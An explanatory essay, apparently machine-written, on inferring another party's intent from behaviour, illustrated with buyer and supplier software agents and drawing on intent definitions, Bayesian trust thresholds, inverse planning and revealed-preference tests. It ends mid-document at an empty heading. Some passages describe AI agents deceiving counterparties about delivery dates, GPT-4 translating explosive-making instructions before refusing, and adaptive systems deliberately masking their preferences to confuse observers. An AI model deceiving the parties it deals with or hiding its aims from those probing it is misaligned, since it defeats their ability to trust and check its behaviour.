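# Inferring another party's intent from its behaviour when its goals cannot be controlled or verified

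## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Intent inference is estimating what another party means to do from what it says and does. People face this problem when they lend money, sign a contract or negotiate a ceasefire, and lawyers, economists and computer scientists have each developed methods for it. It is hardest when one party did not set the other's goals and can neither change them nor look them up. Companies have always dealt with each other under these conditions, and software agents that bargain and place orders for companies now do too.

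Suppose a manufacturer runs a buyer's agent, a program that orders parts, and a supplier runs an agent that quotes prices, promises dates and arranges shipment. The two trade month after month. The supplier's agent may intend to honour its deals, or it may intend to take the buyer's money and deliver as little as it can get away with. The buyer's agent is the *receiver*, the party that observes and must decide how far to trust, and the supplier's agent is the *counterparty*, the party whose intent is in question.

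The receiver sees offers and counter-offers, the wording of messages, what arrives and in what condition, how long each step takes, and the record of past deals. It does not see the reasoning behind an offer, the instructions the supplier gave its agent, or anything the agent computes internally. Some of this information is hidden by design. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google launched in April 2025, lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. The agents need not reveal their memory, proprietary logic or tools, and IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists this opacity among the standard's privacy benefits. The buyer's agent can learn from such a card that the supplier's agent takes orders for bearings, but not whether the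 supplier intends to ship them.

### What it is to intend an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent by a counterfactual test. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have left the garage alone if he had been certain to get the insurance money anyway, so he intended to collect it. He would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend its destruction, although he foresaw it.

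The formal version compares policies, a policy being a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ another it could have followed, U its utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if, for some π′,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held at the values π would have given it],

and no smaller set of outcomes would make this true. The last condition keeps side effects out. If Alice gives to charity for the good it does, for her reputation and for the tax deduction, and would keep her money if she got only one of these, then she intends all three, but not the newsletter that comes with them. The definition also confines intent to situations where the agent's choice matters. A recommender algorithm may show addictive content in order to keep people watching, yet it does not intend the viewing time it gets from a user who has fallen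 asleep with the app running.

Under this test, the supplier can intend to make the buyer wait without intending the harm that the wait causes. Suppose its agent promises delivery on the 1st, knowing that it will ship on the 10th because another customer is paying more for the early batch. The agent foresees that the buyer's production line will stand idle but does not intend it, because it would still have sold the batch elsewhere if the line had been certain to stop for some other reason. It does intend the buyer to wait, because an honest "the 10th" would have served as well if the buyer had been certain to wait whatever date it heard. A receiver looking for exploitation therefore does better to ask what the promise was meant to achieve than whether the supplier wished it harm.

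Ward and colleagues call this subjective intention because it depends on what the agent believes. In their standard example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when, out of nerves, he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who is in fact his uncle. Louis did not intend that death because he believed the pedestrian and his uncle were different people.

They also give a behavioural definition, because an outsider has no access to that picture. An agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed in the real environment. The observer does not need to know the agent's goals. In one of their cases, a game-playing agent had trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient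 reason for its behaviour.

They prove that the two definitions agree under a strong assumption. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it picks the best available policy under every possible change to its surroundings, and it must switch policies only when it gains something by switching. Real systems fit this assumption only loosely, as one of their own trials with the language model GPT-4 shows. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. They suggest two other explanations. Perhaps GPT-4 did not recognise what the text was about until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it did not intend to teach this. Or perhaps the mention of C-4 changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against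 being harmless, in which case the first translation may have been intentional. Under either explanation, the intervention changed more than the one outcome it was supposed to change.

A buyer's agent is also handicapped because the test compares what an agent does with what it would have done in a different situation, and the receiver sees only what it does. The receiver knows that the supplier quoted the 1st, but not what the supplier would have quoted to a customer who could not leave.

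### Bad faith and the things that look like it

A counterparty acts in *good faith* if it means to honour the deal as the other side understands it, and in *bad faith* if it means to exploit or block the deal while appearing to honour it. Contract law has a similar idea. The model rules for commerce drafted by the intergovernmental body UNIDROIT (2016) leave parties free to negotiate and to fail to agree, but make them liable for negotiating with no intention of reaching agreement. The rules also forbid a party to act against an understanding that it created and the other side reasonably relied on.

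*Agreements to negotiate in good faith* (Cohen, 2016), a draft commentary on the negotiation rule, gives an example that fits the counterfactual test. A has no wish to buy B's restaurant, but negotiates at length to stop B from selling it to A's competitor C. Once C buys a different restaurant, A ends the talks. A would never have started them if C had been certain not to buy B's restaurant, so the outcome A intended was to keep C from buying it. The legal notion is somewhat wider than the one used here, since Cohen also counts a party that negligently misleads the other side.

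Four innocent conditions can produce the same acts as bad faith.

*Error* is the most common explanation for a false statement. The supplier's agent may read a stale stock table, confuse two units or invent a date. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, which excludes a model that is merely wrong. The definition also excludes trained reflexes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without considering what its owner believes. One test is whether the dog gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. A supplier's agent that answers every complaint with "shipping tomorrow" could also be repeating a learned response. Researchers can settle such cases, with effort,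 by rewriting a model's prompt and running it again in closely related scenarios, but a buyer cannot do that with somebody else's agent.

*Incapacity* means that the supplier wants to deliver but can't. *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (Coleman, 1982) retells how a manager at the London bank Hambros lent a Norwegian shipowner £200,000 over the telephone, within minutes and without a contract. The manager had to trust the man's honesty and, separately, his ability to repay. The initial loss is the same whether the other party is dishonest or merely insolvent. The difference matters afterwards, because smaller orders or more time may cure incapacity, while a supplier in bad faith will exploit the extra time. Incapacity can also become bad faith if the supplier knows it can't deliver and keeps promising to.

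*Hard bargaining* is much harder to tell apart from bad faith, as a recent American labour case shows. George Washington University Hospital and a union met thirty times between November 2016 and October 2018. The hospital held to proposals for sweeping management rights, a ban on strikes and an end to binding arbitration. In 2021 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that polices such talks, reviewed full transcripts and found this to be lawful hard bargaining, citing the length of the talks and the number of proposals exchanged. It later vacated the decision because one member of the majority had a financial interest in the hospital's parent company. In 2024 a new panel reviewed the same record and found surface bargaining, a show of negotiation meant to prevent agreement. It reasoned mainly that the three proposals together would have left the workers worse off than having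 no contract, and that a party that wants a deal has little reason to insist for so long on terms the other side does better to refuse. Judge Childs (2025) upheld that finding for a federal appeals court in *District Hospital Partners, L.P. v. National Labor Relations Board*. But the court defers to the board wherever the evidence fairly supports two views, so its ruling shows only that bad faith was a supportable conclusion.

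*Legitimate secrecy* covers a supplier's refusal to disclose its costs, its other customers or the reason for a delay. The supplier may have a duty to keep quiet, because the UNIDROIT rules require each party to protect what the other has told it in confidence. Under these rules, silence is fraud only where reasonable standards of fair dealing required disclosure. In Cohen's example of fraudulent silence, one party learns that the other will not get an import licence on which its payment depends, says nothing and signs anyway.

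### Beliefs about types

The same late delivery fits any of these explanations, so the receiver is left with degrees of belief. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 thesis on agents trained by trial and error, likewise replaces the yes-or-no question of intent with a graded score of how strongly behaviour points towards a given goal.

The usual approach is to give the counterparty a *type*, meaning its private goals and instructions, which the receiver doesn't know but can assign probabilities to. The instructions matter when the counterparty is a language model. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that researchers dispute whether such models have intentions at all, since a prompt can put the same model into many different roles. A buyer can mostly ignore that dispute, because it needs to predict what the agent will do under its current instructions. If the supplier rewrites those instructions,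 the type has changed even though the model has not.

With two types, good faith and bad faith, Bayes' rule says how an observation should move the belief:

odds of good faith after = odds before × P(observation if good faith) / P(observation if bad faith).

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the observation is under one type than the other. Suppose the buyer's agent initially assigns a probability of 0.8 to the supplier acting in good faith, which is odds of 4 to 1. A good-faith supplier is late with probability 0.3, due to machine failures, clerical errors and customs delays. A bad-faith supplier is late with probability 0.6. A late delivery then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and halves the odds. A punctual one has a ratio of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75.

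| Deliveries so far | Odds of good faith | Belief in good faith |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| One late | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Two late | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| One on time | 7 to 1 | 0.88 |
| One on time, then one late | 3.5 to 1 | 0.78 |

Multiplying the ratios in this way assumes that, for a supplier of a given type, each delivery is independent of the others. If one dock strike delayed both shipments, the second late delivery adds almost no evidence to the first, and a belief of 0.5 is too harsh.

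The result depends wholly on the gap between 0.3 and 0.6. If the bad-faith type is also late only 0.3 of the time, the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 0.8 however many deliveries are observed. This can happen when a supplier plans to cheat on something else or deliberately copies honest suppliers.

### How much belief is enough

A belief of 0.67 is neither high nor low until the receiver knows what it stands to win and lose. Let g be the average gain from dealing with a good-faith supplier, l the average loss from dealing with a bad-faith one, and zero the value of not dealing. With belief p in good faith, cooperating is worth pg − (1 − p)l on average. That is positive when

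p > l/(g + l),

and the right-hand side is the *trust threshold*. With g = 1 and l = 3 it is 0.75. Coleman states the same condition in odds, as p/(1 − p) > l/g, which suits the table above: the buyer should go ahead while the odds are better than 3 to 1. It begins at 4 to 1 and places the order. One late delivery takes the odds to 2 to 1, and it should stop. Had a punctual delivery come first, the odds after the late one would be 3.5 to 1 and the buyer should carry on.

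The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. Halving the order halves both, so it does not change the threshold. Paying on delivery instead of in advance might cut l from 3 to 1, which would lower the threshold to 0.5, the level the belief reaches after two late deliveries.

Coleman observed that the probability is often the least known of the three quantities. The economist James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that such models assume the probability without explaining its source. Bayes' rule partly answers this objection by specifying how evidence should change the probability, but using it requires a starting belief and the two rates of lateness. The bad-faith rate is harder to determine because the counterparty chooses it.

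James also points out that refusing to deal is rarely the only alternative to trust, since the buyer could pay for inspections. If dealing under inspection is worth m on average, trusting has to be worth more than m instead of more than zero. The threshold then rises to (l + m)/(g + l), which agrees with a formula James cites from Snijders and Keren. With m = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, so at its starting belief the buyer would gain nothing by trusting instead of inspecting. In James's model, inspection also makes the other side more likely to perform, because a shirker who gets caught goes unpaid. A punctual delivery is therefore weaker evidence of good faith under inspection than without it.

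## Inferring goals from actions by assuming the actor is roughly rational

To apply Bayes' rule, the buyer's agent needs the probability of each observation under each type, such as the 0.3 and 0.6 for late deliveries. It could get these by counting cases in records of many suppliers whose intentions later became known, but few buyers have such records, and nobody has them for a new situation. The usual alternative is to derive the probabilities from the goals. An agent mostly does what achieves its goals, so the buyer's agent can predict what the supplier would do under each goal it might have, then compare those predictions with what the supplier does.

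Cognitive scientists call this *inverse planning* because it works backward from the plan to the goal. Computer scientists call it *goal recognition* when they choose from a list of possible goals, and *inverse reinforcement learning* when they estimate a *reward function*, a numerical description of what an agent is trying to achieve.

### From goals to probabilities

The receiver first lists the goals the counterparty might have and gives each a prior probability. For each goal, it then works out how good each available action would be if the counterparty acted sensibly afterwards. Q(s, a; g) is the value of action a in situation s to an agent with goal g. Often this is the negative of the smallest total penalty for any plan that begins with a and reaches g.

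A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest value. If the receiver assumed that, a single slip by the supplier would rule out its true goal for good. So the receiver assumes *noisy rationality* instead: the agent usually picks better actions for its goals, and its errors are rarer the more they cost. The standard formula is the softmax,

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a; g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; g)),

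where the sum runs over all the actions a′ that the agent could have taken. An action that falls short of the best one by d is exp(−βd) times as probable as the best one. The *rationality parameter* β sets how fast the probability drops. At β = 0 the agent acts at random and its actions reveal nothing, while at a very high β it almost never errs.

The receiver then updates its priors by Bayes' rule, using these probabilities for the observed actions and rescaling so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

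This formula can produce the lateness figures. Let β be 1, and suppose the supplier's agent chooses only between shipping on time and shipping late. If punctuality is worth 0.85 more than lateness to a good-faith supplier, it is late with probability 0.3. If lateness is worth 0.41 more than punctuality to a bad-faith supplier, it is late with probability 0.6. The noise then has to represent broken machines and customs delays as well as poor choices. Raising β to 2 with the same values changes the probabilities to 0.15 and 0.69, and one late delivery then lowers the buyer's belief in good faith from 0.80 to 0.47, compared with 0.67 when β is 1.

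Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, compared a model's inferences of this kind with human judgements. They showed 120 participants animations of a person and a robot working together in a grid of locked rooms. The person wanted one of four coloured gems, and the robot could fetch keys and open doors. Half of the animations began with an instruction from the person to the robot. At several points, participants were asked which gems might be the goal. The model's probabilities correlated with the participants' average answers at 0.925 from actions alone and at 0.965 with the instruction.

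One of their sequences shows how long it can take to narrow down a goal from actions alone. The person could walk straight to the green gem, the red gem was nearer to a red door, and the yellow and blue gems were nearer to a blue door. Observers who had read the instruction "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" leaned towards yellow and blue from the beginning. Those who saw only the actions still thought green possible at step 20, when the robot had already picked up the blue key, and didn't catch up with the first group until about step 30, when the robot opened the blue door. But the instruction helped because the person and the robot were cooperating and the person had no reason to mislead the robot.

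The high correlations are also partly due to the choice of β, because Ying and colleagues tried nine settings and kept the one that matched people best. Matching people shows that the model infers goals as they do, but not that its inferences are correct for agents whose goals nobody knows.

### Measuring the detour

Valuing every action in every situation takes a lot of computation. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) instead compared two plans for each goal. An ordinary planning program finds the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions and the most efficient plan that does not. The less efficient the first plan is compared with the second, the less probable the observations are under that goal. The method also works when the receiver has seen only some of the actions. An earlier version kept only the goals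 for which the observed actions were optimal, so it could not handle even slightly wasteful behaviour.

In its simplest form, the comparison measures a detour, the extra steps needed to reach a goal by way of the agent's observed actions. The probability of the observations under a goal is proportional to exp(−β × detour). Suppose a truck leaves the supplier's depot with scarce parts. It may be heading for the buyer's factory, X, or for a rival customer, Y, and the buyer's agent thinks the two equally likely. The route driven so far adds no steps to the trip to X and two steps to the trip to Y.

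| Rationality parameter | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1 | exp(−2) = 0.14 | 0.88 |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | exp(−1) = 0.37 | 0.73 |

Both rows describe the same road and differ only in how careful the buyer's agent assumes the driver is. That assumption can decide what the agent does, because a threshold of 0.75, like the buyer's trust threshold earlier, lies between the two results. The shape of the error curve also matters. If the probability of the path is instead 1/(1 + exp(β × detour)), another common way to turn a cost difference into a probability, X gets 0.81 and 0.65 in the two rows.

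The calculation is simpler still for route-finding problems. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina proved that the resulting probabilities do not depend on the agent's past behaviour, and gave a formula that needs only its starting point and present location. In the exponential version, this is because the cost of the truck's path so far is the same under every goal, so it cancels.

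This is convenient but a little worrying, because a truck that circled the depot for an hour before reaching the junction gets the same confident verdict as one that drove straight there, even though the circling suggests that the driver is lost or hiding something. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) measure how wasteful the agent's behaviour appears and lower the confidence of the whole distribution accordingly. The method is meant for both deceptive and truly irrational agents. It would help the buyer's agent avoid overconfidence, but it doesn't show which kind of agent the other party is.

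### Estimating a whole reward function

Goal recognition needs a list of candidate goals short enough to write down, whereas inverse reinforcement learning searches all reward functions of a given form. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) sets out the classical version for an agent that moves among a finite number of situations. In the supplier's case, these might be "order open", "shipped late", "customer complaining" and "customer lost". Each situation has an unknown cost to the supplier, and the vector c lists these costs.

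Let P(u) be the table of probabilities of moving from one situation to another after action u, P(μ) the same table when the agent follows its actual policy μ, and γ a discount factor below 1 that makes later costs count for less. The total cost the agent can expect from each situation onwards is J = (I − γP(μ))⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix. If the policy is optimal, then

[P(μ) − P(u)] J ≤ 0 for every action u.

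These conditions require the agent's chosen action to lead to a future whose cost is no higher than that of any alternative. Since J is a linear function of c, the conditions are linear inequalities, and a standard solver can find costs that satisfy them. Many sets of costs do, including the useless one that assigns zero to every situation.

To use the procedure, the receiver must know the supplier's policy in every situation, including those that have never come up, and what every action would have led to. The procedure also assumes that the supplier behaves optimally, whereas the softmax allows for mistakes.

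### Goals that concern somebody else

A supplier that wants to keep its customer happy has a goal that refers to the buyer's goals. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, extended inverse planning to such cases by putting one agent's reward inside the other's:

reward of the social agent = w × (expected reward of the other agent) − cost of its own action.

The social agent is a helper if w is positive and a hinderer if w is negative. The size of w sets how much the agent cares about helping or hindering relative to the effort required. To choose an action, the social agent has to predict what the other agent will do, so the model contains one planner inside another. An observer can invert both planners to infer the two agents' goals together, without knowing either goal beforehand.

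The experiment used short videos of a maze that contained a flower and a tree. A small agent tried to reach one of them, but about 40% of its moves failed. A large agent, whose moves never failed, could push the small agent and, in half of the 24 scenarios, could also move a boulder. The large agent's goal was to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent, or hinder it. Twenty adults watched 96 clips, made by stopping each scenario at four different points. After each clip, they chose which of the four goals they thought the large agent had and rated their confidence.

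Ullman and colleagues set β to 2, following earlier work, and compared the model's probabilities with the human answers. They also tested a rival model that did no planning and predicted the answers from ten visual cues, such as how far the large agent had just moved and how close it was to the small one. Each figure below is a correlation with the human answers over all the clips.

| Goal of the large agent | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
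|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cue model was slightly better than inverse planning at detecting when an agent was heading for an object. It also detected reasonably well when the large agent was interacting with the small one, but it often gave helping and hindering about equal odds. Inverse planning correlated with people's judgments of helping versus hindering at 0.73, and the cue model at 0.44. The cue model also generalized poorly to new conditions, even though its weights came from the participants' own answers. It correlated with people's judgments at only 0.42 when fitted to the scenarios without a moving boulder and applied to those with one, and at 0.36 in reverse.

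Helping can take very different forms. In one video the large agent moved a boulder out of the small agent's way and then pushed the small agent onto the flower, while in others it helped by stepping aside. Inverse planning can treat both as helping because it evaluates an action by its effect on the other agent's chances of reaching its goal. This is the strongest reason for a buyer's agent to prefer it to a checklist of friendly and unfriendly behaviour. For example, a supplier that refuses a rush order may seem unfriendly but be protecting the buyer from a faulty batch.

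People's judgments sometimes differed from the model's. In one scenario, the small agent was about to reach the flower when the large one came up, pushed it a step closer and went off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping. The model did not count it as such, because the small agent could reach the flower alone and a helper could have saved effort by staying put. Neither judgment is plainly wrong. The model has a related limitation, which Ullman and colleagues acknowledge. Its helpers act only if the other agent has some chance of success, while people often help with causes they think are lost.

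Bad faith only sometimes involves a goal of hindering. A supplier that exploits the buyer usually wants money and has nothing against the buyer, so its w is close to zero. It is like a large agent that heads for the flower and shoves the small agent out of the way. A firm that negotiates only to prevent a deal, by contrast, does have obstruction as its goal. The buyer's agent should therefore include "maximise our margin on this contract" among the supplier's possible goals, alongside "help" and "hinder". If it leaves that out, it will count a greedy supplier's actions as evidence for one of the other two.

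### Several goals at once

A real supplier pursues more than one goal, such as filling this order, clearing old stock and winning a second customer. Treating every combination of goals as a separate candidate soon becomes unworkable, since ten goals have 1,024 combinations. Dann, Yao and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression*, avoid this by scoring each goal separately. At each step, a goal's score is −log P(a | s, g), which is large when the observed action would be surprising from an agent with that goal. The method takes a moving average of these scores that gives recent actions more weight, then keeps every goal whose average is within a fixed distance of the lowest. It can therefore keep two goals if the recent actions suit both.

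Dann and colleagues tried this in Craft World, a simulated landscape in which two agents gather wood, iron and grass and make things from them. In one run, the observed agent picked up iron. Of the five items it might have been making, only the axe and the bridge need iron, so the method immediately ruled out the bed, the cloth and the rope. The observing agent used such inferences to simulate what the other would do next and to plan around it. They compared this agent with a planner that ignored the other agent and with one that knew the other's goals from the start.

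The tests covered ten scenarios, each with four kinds of partner. In some scenarios the agents sought only their own points, in some they also valued each other's points, and in some each tried to keep the other's score down. The agent that inferred goals beat the planner that ignored its partner in all 40 combinations, by an average of 0.79 points, and scored only 0.20 points less on average than the planner that had access to its partner's goals. In one adversarial scenario, against a partner that took no account of the other agent, the goal-inferring agent finished 1.04 points ahead, compared with 0.23 for the planner that ignored its partner and 1.14 for the planner with access to the partner's goals.

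Two of the scenarios left a true goal off the list of candidates. In the harsher one, the other agent's only goal was sticks, but the list contained only cloth and planks. With the same kind of partner as before, the inferring agent scored 3.94, compared with 3.49 when it ignored the other agent and a far higher 5.06 when it knew the other agent's goal. Planks and sticks both need wood, so the inferring agent could predict competition for wood but not where the other agent would go. Similarly, a buyer's agent whose list omits the supplier's real scheme will settle on the closest scheme on the list, and its predictions will be good as long as the two schemes involve similar actions.

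These results apply only partly to bad faith. The method inferred what the other agent was making, but the scenario specified whether the two were allies or opponents. The method also assumes that the observed agent doesn't know anyone is watching.

### Testing whether any goal fits

All of these methods return an answer even if the actor has no particular goal, because the probabilities of the candidate goals always add up to 1 and one of them always ranks highest. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) points out that inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a utility function exists, and that a prior question is whether any utility function fits the data. Economists have a test for this, which they developed to study shoppers' choices.

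Suppose an agent repeatedly divides a budget between two goods whose prices change. If it buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, it reveals that it likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle was cheaper, it reveals that it likes the first better, assuming that more of any good is always better, because it could have bought the other with money to spare. The agent's choices are consistent if these comparisons never form a cycle that includes a strict preference. Economists call this condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference.

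Two purchases are enough to break it.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 |

At the first prices, the agent paid 4 for two units of the first good when two units of the second would have cost 2, so it must prefer (2, 0) to (0, 2). At the second prices it did the reverse, so it must prefer (0, 2) to (2, 0). No utility function can represent both preferences. The goods could be a supplier's efforts on speed and on quality control, and the prices could be the staff hours each takes in a given month. This supplier puts all its effort into whichever takes more staff hours that month.

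Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, shows that this check is complete. Let v₁, …, v_N be the price vectors and x₁, …, x_N the bundles bought. Krishnamurthy gives the theorem in a form that includes the following equivalence. Some utility function that rises with every good explains all the choices if and only if there are numbers u_k and positive numbers λ_k such that

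u_s − u_k ≤ λ_k v_k · (x_s − x_k) for all k and s.

Here u_k is the utility of the k-th bundle, and λ_k is the extra utility per unit of added budget when that bundle was chosen. In the example, the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ must be positive. With N observations there are N² inequalities in 2N unknowns, and a linear program can determine whether a solution exists.

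If a solution exists, it gives a utility function that fits the record. The receiver can then predict purchases at any new prices by computing which ones would keep the record consistent. The prediction is usually a range, because many utility functions fit the same record.

A single careless purchase can make a long record fail the consistency test, so it helps to measure how badly the record fails. The Houtman–Maks index, which Krishnamurthy describes, is the largest share of the observations that are consistent with each other. In the example, it is one half because dropping either purchase removes the conflict. A supplier's agent that scores 0.95 over a hundred orders probably has a stable aim and makes occasional mistakes.

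### Choosing the probes

An agent can also pass because the test was too easy. If the prices go from (2, 1) to (4, 2) and the agent spends its whole budget of 4 each time, it could have afforded its second choice in the first round, but it can't afford its first choice in the second. The two choices therefore can't conflict, and even an agent that picks at random passes. An agent can fail only if the sets of options it can afford in the two rounds overlap without one containing the other, so a receiver that can influence the prices should choose ones that meet this condition.

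Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, worked this out for a drone testing whether an enemy radar adapts intelligently to what it tracks. They treat the drone's manoeuvres as prices and the resources the radar devotes to each target as purchases. In one version, the radar divides its time among several targets, and a target has a high price if the radar can already predict its position precisely.

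The drone measures the radar's behaviour imperfectly, so even a perfect maximiser may appear to break the inequalities. The test finds the smallest amount of slack that would let them hold and compares it with the largest discrepancy that simulated measurement noise alone would produce. It rejects the hypothesis that the radar is a maximiser only if noise would rarely account for that much slack. This keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting a true maximiser below a level chosen in advance, but the test may still accept an agent that has no consistent aim.

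To reduce that error, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tuned the manoeuvres by trial and error. Their algorithm shifts all the manoeuvres slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and moves them towards whichever gave the lower estimated error rate. They simulated a radar whose preferences changed at random between rounds, with three targets, 20 rounds and considerable measurement noise. With randomly chosen manoeuvres, the test accepted this radar as a maximiser almost every time. After 200 adjustments, it did so only about a fifth of the time, with the other error still held to 5%.

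A buyer's agent can run a similar test by offering a premium for speed on one order and for tighter tolerances on the next, then checking whether some fixed set of priorities could explain how the supplier's agent shifts its effort. As with the radar, it would have to work out in advance which offers best expose an agent without such priorities. It would also have to assume that the supplier's agent responds naturally. Krishnamurthy and colleagues make the same assumption and note that a radar aware of the probing might respond badly on purpose to confuse the observer. Krishnamurthy later reported that a radar can mask much of its utility function in this way with only a small loss in performance.

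A supplier that passes the test has shown that it consistently pursues some goal, but that goal may be to profit at the buyer's expense. An agent that always delivers the poorest quality it expects the buyer to accept has stable preferences and will pass every time. An honest supplier may fail if two managers take turns instructing its agent and one cares about speed and the other about quality. Krishnamurthy uses a version of the test to find malicious agents in a field of sensors, but there the harmless agents move at random, so purposeful behaviour identifies the malicious ones, whereas honest suppliers also act with purpose. A pass mainly justifies the buyer's agent in continuing with inverse planning, because the agent can then reasonably suppose that the supplier's past and future choices serve the same goal.

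## What full observation leaves undecided when nobody is hiding anything

The buyer's agent could not work out what the supplier wants without assuming something about how well the supplier pursues what it wants. This would be true even if the supplier's agent made no attempt to mislead and the buyer's agent knew what it would do in every possible situation, which is more than any real observer will know.

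### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both parts from it.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can be the rule "follow this policy, whatever the reward function". Observation alone therefore excludes no reward function.

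Suppose the supplier's agent can see the buyer's stock levels and delays the buyer's orders in exactly the weeks when stock is lowest. Armstrong and Mindermann give three degenerate explanations that fit any policy, including this one.

| Planner | Reward function | Meaning for the supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy regardless of reward | Zero everywhere | It wants nothing and runs a fixed script |
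| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for any other | It wants to do exactly what it does and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for any other | It dislikes everything it does and always picks the worst option |

These explanations only restate the policy, so nobody would take them seriously as accounts of a supplier. But the reversal in the last row also works on sensible explanations. If a planner p with reward function R produces the policy, so does the reversed planner −p with reward function −R. The delays could come from an agent that wants the buyer to run out of parts and times the delays well, or from one that wants to protect the buyer and gets it wrong every time. A sorting error that made the agent fill the least urgent orders first would be enough to produce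 the second case.

In the formal problem, the buyer would learn nothing new by pointing out the pattern to see whether it stops, because the policy already includes the supplier's reaction to complaints. A supplier that stops may have found its bug or may fear losing the account, and deciding which again requires an assumption about how it plans.

The buyer could ignore this ambiguity if it only had to predict a policy it already knew, but the supplier's intent matters once the planner changes. Suppose the supplier installs a more capable program with the same goal. If the supplier meant well, the delays should stop, but if it meant harm, they will continue and may get worse.

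### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function yields the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. Anyone who has the policy can write each degenerate explanation in a few extra lines of code, so the degenerate explanations are always among the simplest. Reversing an explanation adds only two minus signs, which makes explanations based on malice and goodwill about equally simple.

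This holds for any programming language in which such basic operations are short. Someone could design a language that encodes the sensible explanation as the single character 0, but only if they already knew which explanation was sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must state the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates these people's tastes from their errors has to include such details. The buyer's difficulty doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the reversed explanation ties with the sensible one anyway.

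Choosing between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well requires a *normative assumption* that observation cannot supply, such as a belief about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wanted and where that person went wrong.

Noisy rationality is one such assumption. The good-faith supplier in the earlier example had a rationality parameter β of 1. A supplier with the opposite preference and a β of −1 would be late just as often, and only the requirement that β be positive rules out this second supplier.

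A weaker assumption is that each kind of planner has some probability. Suppose the buyer's agent starts with a belief of 0.8 in the supplier's good faith, which is odds of 4 to 1, and considers two kinds of planner, one that always picks the best action for its goal and one that always picks the worst. It then observes that the supplier always does what hurts the buyer most. The supplier must be either malicious and competent or well-meaning and incompetent, so the odds of good faith are now 4 times P(incompetent)/P(competent).

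| Prior probability that the supplier is competent | Belief in good faith after the record |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 |

These figures are the same after twenty orders or a thousand. The buyer's conclusion depends on what it believed about the supplier's competence before the first order.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measure. A buyer can accept this and still use the model that predicts best, but it would have to check whether the model still fits whenever something changes.

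### Differences the standard models cannot detect

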